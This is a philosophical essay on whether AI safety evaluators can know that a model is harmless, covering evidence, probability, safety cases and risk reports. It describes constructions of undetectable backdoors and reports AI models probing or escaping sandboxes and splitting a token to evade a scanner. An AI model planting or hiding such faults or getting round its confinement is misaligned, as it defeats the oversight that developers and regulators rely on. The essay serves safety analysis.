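The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, is still trying to predict a model's behaviour from its weights. It wants an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network to estimate how the network will behave. The centre's *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with most interpretability research, which aims for a partial understanding that people can follow. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests in 2026 would be unlikely to expose the model, but its weights must contain whatever makes its behaviour change.

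The first results were modest. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two methods on language models with one to four layers. One searches for inputs that cause the rare output, then corrects for the bias the search introduces. The other extrapolates from the model's internal numbers on random inputs. Both beat plain sampling, but the search method did better.

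Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, had more success with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. Their method never runs the network on an input. It follows a whole distribution of possible inputs through the network:

1. Describe the distribution by its averages and by how much the inputs vary, separately and together. For more accuracy, add figures for how far it departs from a bell curve. All these figures are called cumulants.
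2. Use the weights of the first layer to calculate the approximate cumulants of its output.
3. Do the same for each later layer.
4. Read off the average output from the last set of cumulants.

For a network with n units in each layer, sampling to within an acceptable error ε takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, their best method takes time proportional to n/ε², which makes it n times faster, apart from constant factors that grow with the number of layers. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions matched the accuracy of about 1,000 times as much sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as much when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions were less accurate than sampling.

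For rare events, they estimated how often a value calculated by the network would exceed a threshold. The method used about as much computing as running 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method had a relative error of less than 30% for events about 100 times rarer, or roughly 1 in 570,000.

This is impressive, but the networks had random weights, so they had learned nothing and had no dispositions that anyone would worry about. Training adds structure that the method doesn't track, and Wu and colleagues think that dealing with trained or sabotaged networks will probably require a record of how they were trained or sabotaged. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center expects that good estimates for the most advanced models would expose a deceptive model during training,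 even if it behaved well on every training input. But in *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director gives it only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. For now, the only way to find out how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem is to run it on such problems and count the correct answers.

Even if the method succeeded completely, the evaluator's belief might still be like the belief that a lottery ticket will lose. If she learned only that her model sabotages tasks rarely and at random, her belief that the next task will go well would still rest on the odds. She would be better off if the analysis also explained why the model doesn't sabotage code, and if that explanation applied to files she had never tested. The same feature of the model would then explain both her belief and the model's future behaviour,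 as Goldman's version of explanationism requires.

### Faults that nobody can feasibly find

A saboteur may be able to hide a fault in a model even from someone who can examine every weight. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved this for some simple classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example by marking loan applications as "approve" or "refuse".

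One of their constructions works for any classifier. The saboteur adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. When tiny changes to the figures in a loan application carry a valid signature, the model gives whatever answer the saboteur wants. If digital signatures are secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find, just by trying inputs, even one on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who examined the model's workings might still notice the check.

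Goldwasser and colleagues describe another backdoor that even that examination cannot detect, but their proof covers only shallow networks with a random first layer. The saboteur draws the random weights from a subtly altered distribution, then trains the network honestly on clean data. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no feasible computation can distinguish the result from an honest network, even given all the weights and the training data. They gave a similar construction, under a different assumption, for another kind of shallow network.

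These proofs show that such faults can exist, not that ordinary training produces them, and the proof that a fault can be hidden from inspection doesn't cover large language models. Draguns and colleagues (2024) later built backdoors into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, a defender with all the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor, though she might notice that the model contains something odd.

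Researchers have also looked for defences that don't require anyone to find the fault in advance. The Alignment Research Center studied a game in which the defender only has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Its researchers proved that this is feasible for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently, provided the saboteur has to make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. Under cryptographic assumptions, it isn't feasible for computer circuits in general. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the model's task.

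These results limit what an evaluator can learn by inspecting a finished model, but she can also use evidence about how it was made. The fault in the shallow network depends on the saboteur choosing the random weights. If the evaluator generates those weights herself and then trains the network, she can rule out that particular fault, which no feasible inspection of the finished network could do.

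### Proofs about software

A mathematical proof avoids the lottery problem, as no number of tests can, because its premises entail its conclusion. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such work used to take experts years; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

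One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips, a type of processor, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Testers could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs, while the proof covers all of them, including any that an attacker might choose. Someone could still have stated the property wrongly, or the proof checker could have a bug, but then there would be a definite mistake to find. Explanationists have some trouble with this case because it is knowledge by deduction. If their theory implied that nobody could know the conclusion of a checked proof, that would be a reason to doubt the theory.

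Nobody can yet prove in this way that a large model won't sabotage code. A memory error has an exact definition, but whether a change to a program is sabotage can depend on what the program's owners wanted. Programmers also write software in parts they can reason about, and a proof can follow that structure, but training doesn't arrange a model's weights to make them easy to reason about. *Returning to ARC* describes GPT-5.6 as a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic". A proof about a model's conduct would also have to cover the websites, files and people it deals with, whereas the RISC-V proof covers only single-threaded programs and inputs of limited size.

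Developers can prove things about the ordinary software around a model, such as the filter that blocks any payment a person hasn't approved. With such a proof, an evaluator could know that no unapproved payment will get through the filter while it is running, whatever the model tries to do. The proof wouldn't rule out payments that a person approved because the model gave a false reason for them.

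## What may enter the evidence base

An evidence base is the set of propositions that a person or institution may take as given when working out how probable other things are. If an evaluator knows that no unapproved payment will get past her company's filter, she can take this as given when she works out what else might go wrong. Whether she can also take "the model is harmless" as given depends on what may enter her evidence base. In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), Williamson argues that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else.

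### Evidence as knowledge

In one of Williamson's examples, you are watching a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw. Every ball so far has been red. You correctly conclude that the next draw, which you haven't watched yet, was red too. Intuitively, your evidence rules out a black ball on the first draw but not on the draw you haven't seen. If every true and well-supported belief counted as evidence, your evidence would rule out both. Williamson's explanation is that you know the colour of the first ball but not of the one you haven't seen.

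An evaluator may include "the model passed 10,000 tests" in her evidence base because she knows it from the test records. She may include "the model is harmless" only if she knows that too, no matter how probable the tests make it.

On this view, the probability of a hypothesis H is its probability given everything you know:

P(H given E) = P(H and E)/P(E)

Here E is the conjunction of everything you know, and P measures how plausible each proposition was before you had that evidence. Anything in E has probability 1 given E. So if the evaluator knows that her model is harmless, the probability that it is dangerous is zero on her evidence.

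A more lenient rule would admit any proposition above some threshold of probability, such as 99%. But this brings back Kyburg's paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets, the rule would admit, for every ticket, the proposition that it lost, and also the proposition that one ticket won. These can't all be true, so P(E) would be zero and the formula would divide by zero. A higher threshold doesn't help, because there could always be a bigger lottery. Admitting only the true propositions doesn't help either, because the 999 true propositions about losing tickets would together make it certain which ticket won. The same problems arise in the saboteur's lottery of 1,000 models.

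We could avoid the contradiction by admitting the propositions one at a time and recalculating after each. Once "ticket 1 lost" is in the evidence base, each remaining ticket has a 1 in 999 chance of having won. We can continue until only 99 tickets remain, when each is slightly less than 99% likely to have lost. We have then ruled out 901 tickets, although there was a 90% chance that the winner was among them. The chance for each of the other 99 has risen about tenfold, just because we hadn't reached it yet. A regulator who cleared models this way would become more suspicious of the last 99 only because of the order in which she considered them.

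People who accept inductive knowledge may still want to keep it out of the evidence base. Goodman and Salow separate evidential knowledge, such as instrument readings and background information, from inductive knowledge, which goes beyond that evidence. The reading on Bjorn's scale is part of his evidence. He also knows that he weighs more than 155 pounds, but that isn't part of his evidence, so its probability can be below 1. Goodman and Salow could likewise say that an evaluator knows from a clean run that her model is harmless, but that this isn't part of her evidence and its probability can be below 1.

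### Two regulators

Suppose two regulators, Ines and Karl, have read the same test results for a model. Ines decides that she knows the model is harmless and adds this to her evidence base, so she assigns it a probability of 1. Karl assigns it 99.9%. Releasing the model would bring benefits worth $30 million, but if the model is dangerous, releasing it would do $50 billion of damage.

Ines calculates that the expected loss from a dangerous model is zero, so she approves the release. Karl calculates an expected loss of 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, which is more than the benefits, so he refuses. A $5 million monitoring system that prevented nine-tenths of the damage would be worth $45 million to Karl, and he would approve the release with it in place. Ines would consider it a waste of money because she expects no damage. She also has no reason to pay for another test, since no result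 could change her probability.

Then a report arrives about something the model did at another company. The report is 500 times likelier if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless. By Bayes' theorem, each regulator should multiply the odds of danger by 500:

| | Odds of danger before | Odds of danger after | Probability of danger after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 1 to 999 | 500 to 999 | 33% |
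| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Karl's expected loss rises to about $17 billion, and he would presumably order the company to stop using the model. Ines's probability that the model is dangerous stays at zero. Even a report that was a million times more likely if the model were dangerous than if it were safe wouldn't change that, because multiplying zero by a million gives zero.

This resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973 and credited to Saul Kripke. If you know something, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems you may ignore all such evidence. Harman answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Ines may have known last week that the model was harmless, but after reading the report she no longer knows it and has to withdraw it from her evidence base. Williamson also allows people to lose evidence this way. If Ines withdraws the proposition,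 and the rest of her evidence supports 99.9% as Karl's does, she will also arrive at 33%.

It is hard for Ines to know when to withdraw it, because her own probabilities haven't changed and so give her no reason to. To judge how serious the report is, she needs the 99.9% figure, which she stopped using when she decided that she knew. If her office filed only the verdict and not the test results, she may be unable to recover that figure.

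One remedy is to decide in advance what would make her withdraw it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* similarly recommends that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Its reason is that developers are actively trying to give their models some of the abilities that DeepMind's safety case says Gemini lacks, because those abilities make a model more useful.

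On Williamson's view, Ines can also be wrong about what her evidence is. If the model is dangerous, she never knew that it was harmless, so its harmlessness was never part of her evidence, although she thought it was. The probability that it was harmless, given her actual evidence, was always 99.9%. This explains her mistake, but she can identify it only after the damage, because her records would look the same if the model were harmless.

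The harder case for Williamson is the one in which Ines does know that the model is harmless. The probability of danger on her evidence is then zero, and monitoring seems to be worth nothing. That is hard to accept, because the surgeon in Jessica Brown's example knows which kidney to remove and should still check the notes. Defenders could reply that Ines doesn't know because so much is at stake, but that would bring back the problem of the hobbyist and the developer. Goodman and Salow's narrower evidence base avoids the problem more simply. Ines could know that the model was harmless while the probability of this on her evidence stayed just below 1, and she could still pay for the monitoring.

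### Twenty premises

A safety case has many premises, and it makes a large difference whether we treat them as known or as probable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an argument that its makers can defend. Suppose such an argument has twenty premises, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. If each is 98% likely and they are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

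0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67

There is therefore about a one in three chance that at least one premise is false. If the premises aren't independent, the probability that they are all true could be anything from 60% to 98%. For independent premises, that probability would reach 98% only if each premise were about 99.9% likely.

If the developer knows all twenty premises, multi-premise closure allows her to combine them and know the conclusion. On Williamson's view, each premise then has a probability of 1, and so does the conclusion. There is no risk to add up, and adding a premise does no more harm to a long argument than to a short one.

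The objection is that closure hides the risk. Suppose 300 developers each write a safety case with twenty independent premises, and each premise has a 98% chance, in the ordinary sense, of being true. About 100 cases will contain at least one false premise. A defender of closure can correctly say that the developers of those 100 didn't know all their premises, so closure never led anyone from knowledge to a false conclusion. But all 300 developers may feel equally sure, and a regulator who combines the premises without counting the risk will approve all 300 cases.

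A reviewer might accept each premise of a safety case, and accept that together they entail the conclusion, but still not accept the conclusion. Hawthorne, arguing the other side, compares such a person to the foolish Tortoise in a story by Lewis Carroll. Hill and Schechter reply that the reviewer only sounds foolish. People don't usually list premises and point out what they entail unless they accept the conclusion and want their audience to accept it, so the refusal is surprising. But the reviewer's answers could still all be true. An engineer who says "I have no quarrel with any one of these, but I doubt that all twenty are right" makes sense, and may be doing her job well.

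A premise can also look like ordinary knowledge and turn out to be false. DeepMind's safety case includes the premise that people working under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, and cites "threat modelling and examples" in support. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat modelling behind it, only a short paragraph about how oversight of employees had worked in the past. They also found a counterexample in the trading firm Knight Capital, which released faulty code on 1 August 2012 that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

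A premise about safeguards can fail in a similar way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for these chats for eleven months. "The filters are running" doesn't sound like a lottery proposition, and most people would have thought the company could know it by checking a setting. Any safety case with the premise that all conversations passed through those filters would have been unsound, however good the filters were.

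The reviewers of DeepMind's case used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. This standard is closer to knowledge than to a probability. It is useful for examining one premise at a time, because the reviewer has to look for the specific thing that might be wrong. But after examining all twenty premises, she should still ask how likely it is that she missed something in at least one of them.

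### What developers write

A developer that "cannot rule out" a danger admits that it doesn't know the danger is absent. In August 2026, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's wording became firmer as its evidence grew. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" its critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote "We now believe" that Astra met the threshold. The company had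 slowed down before it believed this, let alone knew it. That is sensible, because a danger only has to be likely enough to justify a precaution.

Anthropic mostly states its conclusions about misalignment as judgments of likelihood. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Some headings in later documents give no likelihood. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", and the *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment" as one of its claims. Headings leave out qualifications, so these may overstate how sure the company was. But read literally,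 they are the kind of proposition Ines added to her evidence base.

By August, Anthropic was wording its headings more cautiously. Its August risk report makes eight main claims about misalignment, and in seven it claims only that something is likely, unlikely or low. For example, models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The exception is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which is an odd claim to leave unqualified because tests can't easily support it. If the company has overlooked a way for models to cause harm, it probably hasn't tested for that either. The report does, however, list some ways its assessment might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

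Calling a risk "unlikely" is more honest than flatly denying it, but such words are hard to combine. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean a 60% chance that the defences work. She would then put the chance that pervasive misalignment exists and the defences fail at 2%. Another reader who takes the same words to mean 0.5% and 80% would put it at 0.1%, 20 times lower. Anthropic evidently treats its words as a scale, since in June 2026 it corrected the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. But without numbers, a reader can't tell how much difference the correction made.

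A verdict on one model can also become a premise in assessing the next. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning alignment properties. Three weeks later, the August report raised the company's rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anyone who had relied on the July reasoning needed to recheck the premise about Fable 5. This is easier when the premise is a dated, graded verdict than when it is "Fable 5 is safe".

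Anthropic also wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" for Model 2, an internal model it had no plans to release, than it had been in earlier reports. It explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in models' capabilities. All of those test results could still be in the evidence base, but they were no longer good evidence for the conclusion.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to confine it, so that it could post its results on a public website. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so the model split the token in two and put it back together later. OpenAI paused access, added safeguards and restored access to a limited group. It then wrote that it had "not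 observed any serious circumvention" in the several weeks since. This report of what OpenAI observed can enter the evidence base. The claim that the model will not get round the safeguards would need much more support. OpenAI didn't make that claim, and it also wrote that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how the company tries to prevent harm from training to public release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news article from 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's position that developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm from models still in research. OpenAI therefore uses four layers of protection. It trains the model to behave as intended, limits what the model can reach, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what the model does. If one layer fails, another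 is supposed to stop or limit the harm.

An argument from several layers doesn't need "the model is harmless" as a premise. One false premise out of twenty was enough to ruin the safety case, but here every layer has to fail. If each of the four layers had a one in ten chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be one in 10,000. The failures may not be independent, though, since a model clever enough to escape its sandbox may also be clever enough to fool a monitor.

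In one real case, one layer of protection worked after another had failed. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the barrier around its environment and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for about another two and a half hours. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Anyone who had taken "the training environment has no internet access" as given had to withdraw that assumption.

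OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

### Knowing that harm is unlikely

When Anthropic calls a risk "very low", it may still be claiming to know something. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a belief with probabilistic content, such as the belief that harm is unlikely, can be knowledge in the same way as an ordinary belief can. She represents this content as the set of all probability assignments that give harm a low probability. Someone believes that harm is unlikely if her own degrees of belief belong to that set.

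It seems that the evaluator could know that a finished model probably has no hidden trigger, just as someone who hasn't heard the result of a lottery knows that her ticket has probably lost. It might be simpler to say that the evaluator knows an ordinary proposition about chances, but that works better before a lottery draw, when each ticket has a definite chance of winning. A finished model already either has a trigger or doesn't, so there may be no chance left for her to know about.

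The best argument for Moss's view is that a probabilistic belief, like an ordinary one, can be right by luck. Suppose an evaluator opens the wrong file and reads the test results for another company's model. Those results support a 99.9% probability that the model is harmless, and by coincidence the results for her own model support the same probability. She has the right number and, as far as she can tell, a good reason for it, but she doesn't seem to know that her model is probably harmless. She is like the person in Russell's example who reads the correct time from a stopped clock.

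The distinction matters when outsiders check a developer's claims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument in February that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low. On Moss's view, METR's objection is that Anthropic hadn't shown that it knew this. She similarly holds that the court in a civil case should know that the defendant is probably liable, rather than just be confident of it.

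Probabilistic knowledge also makes accumulated risk easier to see. If a developer knows that each of twenty premises is at least 98% likely, she can deduce that the probability of all twenty being true is at least 60%. She can accept multi-premise closure without reservation, because the risk is part of what she knows and she carries it into the conclusion.

An obvious objection is that only truths can be known. If the model turns out to have had a hidden trigger, it is unclear whether the evaluator knew that it probably had none. The saboteur who planted the trigger knows that the model is dangerous, and it would be strange to say that he knows this while she knows that it is probably harmless. The best reply is that "probably" depends on which possibilities the speaker has to take seriously. The evaluator can then truly say that she knew harm was unlikely, and the saboteur can truly deny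 it, because his information rules out her answer. People talk this way about weather forecasts after an unexpected storm. But this reply makes the truth of a company's claim depend on who is assessing it, which was one of the main problems with contextualism.

A regulator also should not treat a probabilistic claim as permanent evidence. If Ines had taken "the probability of danger is at most 0.1%" as permanently given, the incident report could not have raised her probability above 0.1%. She can know on Monday that danger is unlikely and lose that knowledge on Tuesday, after the report arrives.

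### Doing without knowledge

Many Bayesians, who represent beliefs by degrees of confidence called credences, would say the example of the two regulators shows that good decisions don't require the concept of knowledge. Karl worked out his expected loss, saw what monitoring was worth and responded correctly to the report without asking whether he knew anything, while Ines made a mistake because she did ask. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against ever giving a probability of 0 or 1 to something that isn't a matter of logic, because no later evidence could change that probability. Hill and Schechter also think that decisions have more to do with rational degrees of belief than with what people know, though they don't argue that knowledge is useless.

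The best argument against the Bayesians is that Karl had to treat "this report has arrived" as certain before he could use Bayes' theorem to update on it. If credences were all that mattered, he could have started from anything he felt sure of, including a rumour. Williamson's clear answer is that Karl may start only from what he knows.

Bayesians have a good reply, which comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A person can revise her other credences in response to evidence without being certain of the evidence. Suppose Karl is only 99% sure that the test results belong to this model and not to another. If they do, the probability of danger is 0.1%, and if they don't, it is 5%. His overall probability of danger should be

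0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% ≈ 0.15%

A 1% doubt about the file therefore raises his expected loss from $50 million to about $75 million. Someone who entered "the model passed 10,000 tests" in her evidence base would have missed this increase.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't restrict where the 99% comes from, though. If Karl were 99% sure of the file only because he wanted to finish work early, the calculation would be the same. Bayesians can answer that good credences have a good record, meaning that about 99% of the things a person is 99% sure of should turn out to be true. Karl could check this for test files, because there are plenty of them, but hardly for verdicts that a model is 99.9% likely to be harmless. He would need thousands of such verdicts and would have to find out which of the models were dangerous. For those verdicts, he has to ask whether his reasons are good, which is the question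 theories of knowledge are meant to answer.

Another worry is that two people can have the same credence on very different grounds. One evaluator may be 99.9% sure that her model is harmless because 999 in 1,000 such models are. Another may have started at 50% and reached 99.9% because of her tests. Bayesians can represent this difference too, by asking how each would respond to new evidence. If the tests turned out to be worthless, the evaluator who relied on them would fall back to 50%, while the other would stay at 99.9%. Bayesians can therefore explain why the evaluators are in different positions without mentioning knowledge. They may still want to mention it if a court or regulator treats only one of the evaluators as entitled to act.

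The most practical argument for taking some things as given is that nobody can keep track of a probability for everything. Twenty premises can be true or false in more than a million combinations, and if the premises aren't independent, a complete Bayesian analysis needs a probability for each combination. In practice, organisations treat most questions as settled, much as someone budgeting for a sailboat ignores their lottery ticket. But Hill and Schechter add that such shortcuts can go wrong when there are very many possible outcomes, each with a small probability. This is often true of a safety case, where it may be safe to ignore any one of hundreds of unlikely failures but not all of them together.

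A regulator can reasonably take as given that the tests took place, that the results belong to the right model and that the company released the version it tested, provided somebody has checked. She would gain little from assigning each a probability. Harmlessness is different because the whole decision depends on it. Karl gave it a probability of 99.9% and concluded that he should pay for monitoring that Ines thought was worthless.
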